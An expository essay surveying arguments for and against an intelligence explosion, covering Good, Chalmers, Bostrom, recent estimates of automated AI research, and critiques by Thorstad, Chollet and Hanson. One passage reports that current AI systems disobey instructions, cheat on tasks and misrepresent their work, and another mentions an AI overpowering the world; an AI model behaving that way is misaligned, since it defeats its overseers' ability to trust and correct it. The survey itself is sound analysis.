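# Whether an intelligence explosion will occur in the coming decades, and why forecasters leave it out

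## What an intelligence explosion is, and what an incremental forecast assumes

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that would follow if AI systems took over AI research. It would make AI far better than humans at most tasks. Nobody knows whether one will happen in the coming decades, but anyone who predicts what the world will look like in 2050 makes an assumption about it. Those who leave it out are assuming it won't have happened by then.

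### From Good to the present

The British statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

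In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length, named the event "the Singularity" and added the claim that existing models of the world fail beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast Good's thesis as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement in a machine's thinking produces. The phrase was once marginal in the field and is now central to it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

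### Four meanings

The terms are widely used, but writers don't agree on what they mean. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from 28 publications and found that most of the terms were coined once and never used again. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and similarly found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover very different ambitions. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish four things.

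The weakest is any feedback from AI to AI research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) deliberately defines "recursive self-improvement" this broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, count Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who use the term for any such feedback. On this reading, the process began about a decade ago. Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better methods for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices.

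Full automation of AI research is a much higher bar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes AI's ability to do all the research from companies' use of it. AI might match people on both quality and cost while companies still employ people, because new practices spread slowly or because the law requires it.

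The same economists care most about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Full automation does not guarantee it. A fully automated laboratory still slows down if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or if it runs short of something that cleverness cannot replace. Good did not address these possibilities when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

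Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. He offers it as a simple process to begin from, not as an argument by analogy. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. When *k* is below 1, neutrons still knock out other neutrons, but the chain reaction dies away. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Feedback therefore sustains growth only if it is strong enough. Self-sustaining acceleration requires more than this, because each doubling must take less time than the last, whereas the reactor's doubling time stayed constant.

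In its strictest sense, an intelligence explosion is growth to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only in this sense, and Ord calls it singular growth. Growth can keep accelerating without being singular. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles in one year, then in half a year, then in a quarter, and so on. The intervals add up to two years, so capability passes every finite level before the two years are over. If the doublings instead take one year, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, growth still eventually outruns any exponential, but the intervals add up to an unlimited span of time, so capability is finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The people who build singular models expect them to stop matching reality before the date at which they reach infinity, and hope that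 they fit well until then.

Economists have added their own measures, which track output rather than intelligence. In Cunningham's collection, William Nordhaus defines the "Singularity" as economic growth of more than 20% a year, and Tom Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is about something broader still, a century of technological progress in a few years. Any of these might follow from an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky warned against treating them as the same thing, because an economy can speed up a great deal without anyone building a machine smarter than the smartest human.

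### Has it begun?

These differences explain many public disagreements. By Anthropic's count, its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People at the AI companies still choose the research goals and check the results, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Nobody in the debate disputes this general picture. Yet Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes the feedback loop as "already running at Anthropic", while Anthropic says of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". The newspaper is referring to feedback, while the company means full autonomy, which the newspaper agrees does not exist.

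Someone who cares about self-sustaining acceleration would give a third answer and need a different kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to accelerate unaided. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since AI coding agents came into use. They infer that self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, but they think the gain per point has been increasing recently, and they describe the calculation as tentative.

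In this report, an "intelligence explosion" is a rapid acceleration, with AI doing the AI research, that takes AI far past humans at most tasks. The gains must be large and general. A burst of progress that fades while people are still better at most things would not count, nor would a system that became superb at tuning AI software but stayed ordinary elsewhere, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues take seriously. Capability doesn't have to grow without limit, and the supply of chips can grow too. "Recursive self-improvement" means, in Ord's broad sense, AI systems helping to make better AI systems. This can be happening today even if an intelligence explosion never comes.

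### The loop and its measures

AI systems do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Some of this work produces better algorithms, which are methods for turning data and computation into a capable model. A company then uses these algorithms to train its next model, which is more capable than it would otherwise have been. The new model does more of the research, or does it better, and the cycle repeats. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

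The strength of the feedback loop is the product of two effects: how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and how much those algorithms raise the capability of the next model. If a 10% gain in capability speeds up discovery by only 1%, the loop is weak even when the second effect is strong.

Compute is computing power. AI companies use it to train models, run finished models (including those that do research) and test new ideas in experiments, so these uses compete for the same chips.

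Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and they note that a fuller account would also look at what models can do with their training.

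Capability itself is harder to quantify, and two measures of it recur in the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Combining them helps because a single benchmark can't distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right. The 15% and 9% figures above come from this index.

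METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. Cunningham and colleagues consider both the index and the time horizon flawed.

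### Incremental and conditional forecasts

An incremental forecast is a long-range prediction that extends present trends and assumes no break in them. For example, if world output keeps growing by 3% a year, which is close to its recent pace, the world economy will be about twice as large in 2050 as in 2026. Allowing for ageing populations or damage from climate change might change that multiple to 1.8 or 2.3. But if growth stayed at 3% until 2040 and then jumped to Davidson's threshold of 30%, output would grow about 1.5-fold in the first 14 years and 13.8-fold in the last ten, making the economy of 2050 about 21 times its 2026 size. An intelligence explosion might not raise output nearly that fast, but if it did, the adjustments for ageing and climate would have made little difference to the forecast's accuracy.

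An incremental forecast can still predict rapid change. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. AI that can complete a day's work now could, in two years, complete 64 working days' worth, or about three months. This forecast is incremental because it assumes only that the doubling time stays the same. A person might accept both this fast extrapolation for AI and a slow one for the economy, and only later ask whether both can hold for long.

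A forecaster can also attach a condition. "World output will double by 2050" is an unconditional forecast, and it is wrong if an explosion sends output to ten times its present level. "If there is no intelligence explosion before 2050, world output will double by then" is a conditional forecast. If an explosion does happen before 2050, this forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

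The condition affects how confident a forecaster should be. Suppose she is 90% sure that output in 2050 will fall within some range around double, provided that no explosion occurs. She also gives an explosion a 20% chance and thinks it would almost certainly push output outside that range. Her unconditional confidence in the range is then about 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If she publishes the 90% without the condition, readers will think she is surer than she is.

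People who think about the long-range future take three positions on an intelligence explosion. Some think it is likely, and perhaps near. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its latest update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Others think it is unlikely, including the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, who sets out a sceptic's view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). A third group thinks forecasters should predict everything else as though no explosion were coming. This is advice about method, so a person can follow it while thinking an explosion more likely than not.

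## The case that an explosion is likely

Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept some version of the argument Good set out in a few lines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke that argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### The argument in premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

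1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, greater-than-human AI will follow soon after.
3. Once greater-than-human AI exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision not to build the next machine. He doesn't count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

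His timescales are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect nothing unusual by 2050. People who now think an explosion is near accept the same steps but expect them to come much faster.

Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI will arrive is that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. Going a little beyond the smartest person then requires only a modest extension of whatever method worked. The argument depends most on the step to superintelligence, because the machines themselves have to make a long run of improvements. For this step, he relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent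 systems.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might shrink. If one machine improves on its predecessor by ten points, the next by five, the next by two and a half, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument assumes a minimum size for every improvement, which rules this out. That answer is correct, but McDermott can still deny that real machines would keep improving by that much. Whether they would is an empirical question about AI research.

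Steps of a fixed size would produce an explosion only if each took less time than the last. Chalmers describes one way the steps could get quicker, which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AI systems design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double a chip's speed. Once they run on the faster chips, they do the same two years of work in one calendar year, and after the next doubling, in six months.

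Chalmers's reply covered 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about four authors or teams who thought an explosion likely and about seven who rejected the idea wholeheartedly. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in any detail.

### Why AI research might come first

Chalmers starts from AI that matches people generally, while recent versions of the argument start from the narrower ability to do AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research". A system that can't fold laundry or run a hospital ward could still find a better training algorithm.

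Chan and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of this view. CASP, an AI research and policy programme at the University of Cambridge, published their paper on 28 September 2026. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that the 22 authors speak for themselves, not their employers. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition concerns pace and doesn't require AI to end up far better than people at most tasks, although they think that could quickly follow.

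People who think an intelligence explosion is likely expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and it has many clear measures of success, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error. The first company to automate it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work better than they know other industries' work, and they have more data about it.

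Recent progress gives this expectation some support. In 2023 AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, but the best can now complete tasks that take hours or days. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the conference. But today's systems disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that people should take full automation within a few years seriously, a weaker claim than predicting it.

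### Researchers that a company can copy

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and nobody can copy a good one. Once a company had trained an AI system that could do expert research, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The copies could work in parallel and without sleep, and each would think faster on better chips. When the company trained a better model, it could switch every copy over at once, whereas human scientists have to learn a better way of working one at a time.

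Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce would be. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. In tests on AI research problems, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so they count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

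The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If one of them has 5,000, even the bottom of the range is 400 times that number.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems, which nobody has built yet, will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. They might need far more. If a day of expert work took 50 million tokens instead of 500,000, OpenAI's chips would support 200,000 researchers. That is still 40 times a staff of 5,000, so the conclusion would hold even if the token figure were 100 times too low. The calculation also assumes that all the computing power now serving customers would go to research. The 500,000 figure measures how much text the models wrote, not whether they did what a top researcher would have done in the same time.

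To judge how much so many more researchers would speed up research, Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, in which today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower and AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but adding workers doesn't speed up work as much as removing them slows it. A restaurant that cuts its cooks from ten to one will serve far fewer meals, but if it goes from ten to a hundred, it won't serve ten times as many, because it has the same number of stoves. Extra AI researchers would likewise share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra researchers might duplicate one another's work, that some problems have to be solved in order, and that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

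The workforce of AI researchers would keep growing after it first appeared. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. If companies could cut the computing needed at those rates, the same chips would support 100 times as many AI researchers within eight months to two years. Part of the fall in price came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, according to the paper.

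Ord points out that calculations like these describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because they model researchers becoming cheaper and more numerous but not smarter. He regards them as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why software might be enough

Many people who expect an explosion think it could happen without new chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this possibility for two reasons. First, AI systems are improving quickly at work that produces better software, by which they mean the data, algorithms, code and working methods behind an AI system. Second, a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

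80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the matter to whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or researchers twice as effective, and these can produce the next doubling. Quality must more than double for progress to accelerate, because exact doubling would only keep growth at a constant rate, as in Fermi's reactor.

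Chan and colleagues think that past data point towards acceleration. In their model, progress becomes ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, if the returns to research hold up and nothing else gets in the way. They give several reasons to doubt this result. The data come from years in which companies' computing power was also growing fast, so analysts may have credited software with gains that depended on bigger computers. The estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour, which could bias them either way. Economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than an explosion. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true returns could be higher.

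Other obstacles could matter even if ideas remain easy enough to find. The paper's evidence on computing power is mixed. If researchers can test new ideas only in experiments that grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, the obstacle is much weaker. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the paper has no direct evidence on how much this would slow the loop. It also has no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

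The paper concludes that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion that fits the existing evidence, but it gives no probability. To call an explosion likely, a reader has to judge that none of these obstacles will be decisive, and the paper says that the data on several of them do not exist. It calls on governments to collect those data from AI companies, including how the companies divide their spending between human researchers, AI researchers and experiments.

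### How much room is left

Even strong feedback could not improve AI software much if it were already close to the best possible. If only a tenfold gain in efficiency remained, the loop would end after efficiency had doubled three or four times. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore include the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity in their model, alongside the returns to research and the initial speed-up from automation.

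People who expect an explosion think the distance is large. Chalmers argues that human thinking is unlikely to be near the limit of what physics allows. A comparison with human learning gives a more concrete reason. A thirteen-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while companies train large language models on more than 10 trillion. The child is still better at some things, despite learning from at most 1/100,000 as many words.

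The comparison between children and the model is not entirely fair, because children also learn from years of seeing, touching and being corrected, and they inherit a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape. A company might not be able to match a child's learning by rewriting software, since some of the child's advantage may depend on how brains are built. But children do prove that it is physically possible to learn much more from much less text.

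Suppose algorithms could still become a million times more efficient. A training run that now takes 100,000 chips for 90 days would then take the equivalent of one chip for nine days. Alternatively, a company could run all 100,000 chips for 90 days and train a system that would need a million times as much computing power to train with today's methods, and nobody knows what such a system could do.

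Steady progress would produce a gain of this size before 2050, without an explosion, if that much improvement is possible and the trend lasts. It would take about 15 years at the rate of 2.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues found for models of GPT-2's ability. It would take seven and a half years at the faster rate that Chan and colleagues use, an estimate in which software doubles the efficiency of training every four and a half months. An explosion would produce the gain sooner, perhaps within a few years of full automation, and people would have much less time to adapt to each stage.

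### Chips and factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. AI systems could improve their own software, which is the fastest route. They could design better chips, which AI already helps to do. They could also produce more chips, eventually by running the factories with robots. Each loop could speed up the others, because better or more plentiful chips would support more AI researchers and more experiments.

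Feedback loops that run through hardware would start slowly, since someone has to build the factories, but they could keep AI improving if software progress stalled. A shortage of chips for experiments might halt a software explosion, but only until more chips arrived. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware together in which fast enough automation of research on both could in principle produce an explosion, even though some tasks stay hard to automate.

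Aschenbrenner expects the process to spread through the whole economy, with superintelligent systems solving robotics, making great advances across science and technology within years, and setting off an "industrial explosion". Someone could accept a software explosion and still reject this claim. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that surpassed people generally might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve the results.

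In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that technology could advance very rapidly even without a software loop. They assume that AI does not improve itself, that companies stop adding computing power in the near term and that algorithms improve more slowly than they do now. They still expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. This would not be an intelligence explosion as defined here, since AI progress need not accelerate. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a forecaster who rules out a software explosion still can't assume that technology will keep its present pace until 2050.

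### Whether intelligence is one thing

Calling machines "far beyond" human intelligence makes sense only if intelligence comes in degrees. Many people doubt that it does. A chess program beats every human at chess and can do nothing else, and it isn't obvious where it would rank on a single scale with a nurse or a novelist. Chalmers accepts that his premises depend on comparing the intelligence of different systems, and he uses a single measure as a simplification.

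The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least track something people care about, so machines that scored enormously higher on it would still matter enormously. Other critics said that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that the argument works just as well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", and that engineers can give AI a body and a social setting if it needs them.

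He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence, only some ability that helps a system make successors with more of the same ability. Skill at AI research is one such ability. The loop depends on whether the system can build a better AI researcher, not on whether it is "really" more intelligent than a novelist. Ord notes that economists' models avoid the problem in a similar way, by tracking how efficiently AI uses computing power.

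This reply preserves the argument for a feedback loop, but it leaves open how far other abilities would rise along with skill at AI research. Chalmers's version assumes that the abilities people care about would at least roughly keep pace. Chan and colleagues are less sure. They think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or at attacking computer systems long before it became superhuman in general, partly because of differences in the feedback available. An AI system that changes a training algorithm can often run a quick test and learn from the result. In biology, it may have to rely on evidence from the physical world, which is noisier and takes more time and money to collect.

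## The case that no explosion is coming

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming hold three views. Some think it could never happen. Others think it might happen, but not in the coming decades. Others expect AI to change the world, and even to help build better AI, but gradually, without progress ever becoming too fast for people to keep up. These differences matter when interpreting new evidence. An AI system that writes most of a company's code refutes the view that machines could never contribute to AI research, but someone who believes in gradual progress would expect such a system.

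### Whether the growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, much of what other critics dispute, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But an explosion, as he defines it, also requires machine intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth, though he doesn't claim it is physically impossible.

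Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI would be different. The first is that an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, needs extraordinary evidence. The strength of this argument depends on that initial probability. Yudkowsky starts with a higher one because he compares an explosion with the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, both of which changed the pace of everything afterwards. The claim can also be weaker than Thorstad's version, since AI could far surpass people at most tasks without becoming a thousand times more intelligent on any scale.

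Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where each catch takes longer than the last. AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. The best reply is that all of this is true, but more research effort can make up for it. Chips kept improving at a steady rate for decades, even as each improvement took more research, because companies kept adding researchers. If better AI supplies the extra effort, progress could accelerate even as discoveries get harder. Thorstad himself notes that some models of an explosion already include falling research productivity.

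Bottlenecks could also prevent an explosion. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would go only ten times faster, however clever the AI became. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, since mines, chip factories and power supplies take time to build. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. A bottleneck of that size would eventually stop progress from accelerating, but perhaps only after AI had become far more capable than people.

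Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Yudkowsky answered arguments of this kind in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. A limit gives little reassurance unless it is close, and most of Thorstad's examples are limits on hardware, which don't show how much software can still improve.

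His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and another 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the explosion to produce a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and wrote that no plausible one had appeared. METR's time horizon, which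 has been doubling every few months, is now a candidate. But companies were also adding computing power exponentially during that growth, so the trend doesn't show that performance would keep doubling without the extra chips.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis about intelligence and design by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

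Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design skill alone, but Turing's computers had no obvious design skill.

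Today's AI systems can help build their successors, so researchers can now measure how much each generation contributes to the next. This is a better test of Chalmers's claim than anything available in 2010. But it covers only existing generations, and Thorstad's doubt is about later ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort going into AI divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose AI does the designing, so effort rises in proportion to intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 18 months in Bostrom's example.

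Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems become easier to improve, by supposing that their capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thinks roughly matches the history of computing. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because doubling the capacity of chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also objects that doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double a machine's intelligence.

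The objection about effort is weaker than it looks. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement, not for each doubling. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold. Even with 18 times the effort, the effort per added unit fell more than 100,000-fold, and extending that trend in Bostrom's equation still gives infinite growth. The objection about intelligence is much stronger. If intelligence rose by equal steps each time hardware doubled, each step took more effort than the last, and the equation doesn't even give exponential growth. Bostrom's historical argument therefore fails unless he can defend a measure of intelligence that rises in proportion to computing power.

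Bostrom also lists ways an early system might improve quickly, such as by being trained on a whole library. Thorstad finds several of these plausible but sees no reason the gains would continue. Companies have since trained models on trillions of words without producing superintelligence, which supports him on this point.

### Whether a better mind would build a better mind

In November 2017, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that a machine could have general intelligence, but Chollet argues that intelligence always depends on a situation: a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems.

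Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain is adapted to hands, a mouth and a moving head, so it might not survive for long in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak or think as other people do, and someone with great potential who lived 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. No single person could build an AI system from nothing. He thinks a somewhat superhuman AI couldn't build a much better one alone either, and would instead work on it alongside the rest of civilisation.

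Yudkowsky's main reply is that the same argument would rule out human beings. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, but humans, whose brains are somewhat larger, walked on the Moon. Chollet observes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a much larger mind, or one running a million times faster, could do.

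Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned go in 2017 by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games. It surpassed everything people had learned about go over centuries. This is a counterexample to the idea that a machine must depend on a culture's stored knowledge. But go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one immediately. Chollet's argument is stronger where a machine has to learn from slow events in the outside world.

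One of Chollet's supporting arguments, based on the "no free lunch" theorem, is bad. Under the theorem, no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this a trivial fact that is of no use for understanding AI. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, while people and machines need to do well only in the actual world, which has many.

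Chollet's other main argument, which doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, is that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. An investor who makes money has more to invest, and a science that makes discoveries has better tools for making more. But in each case, he says, other obstacles arise, and progress ends up linear or levels off. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, as people have found ways round one shortage after another. That refutes the claim that such systems never grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that they explode, which would require the percentage growth rate itself to rise.

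Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has recently made only linear progress, though he blames human institutions. He guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for computers. Both men expect bottlenecks, but they disagree about how much those would slow progress.

Aaronson and Yudkowsky both give the title of Chollet's essay as "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", but Chollet's website has "Implausibility", which fits his later statements better. In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, so at least in that clip he believes in gradual progress.

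### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view by studying how innovation happens. He debated Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for the sudden rise of a single AI system that improves itself until it can overpower the world.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Hardly any investor would believe the plan, and Hanson wonders why a self-improving AI should be more credible.

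Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. If a small group with a head start could get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them. He doesn't think a few missing insights held Engelbart back.

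Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team work but didn't give them better brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the designer itself. Hanson answered that the loop would have to be much stronger than everything slowing it down. Anyone can choose two things that speed each other up, ignore the rest and get equations that go to infinity. In real economies, dozens of factors change together, and growth usually stays exponential.

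Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how far intelligence could improve beyond the human level. Yudkowsky thought that correcting the obvious flaws in human thinking, such as following false leads and clinging to silly ideas, could make the mental part of science at least 1,000 times faster. Hanson replied that people can notice a flaw without knowing how to design a mind that lacks it, just as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

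Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large pieces. In notes published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many little things, with an occasional bigger one. AI has turned out lumpier than this suggests, in that a fairly simple kind of neural network, trained on enough text, can now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, and nobody had to build a separate machine for each. Hanson's view has held up better on how these systems developed, because several companies have built them and they have improved through a long series of releases rather than one secret discovery.

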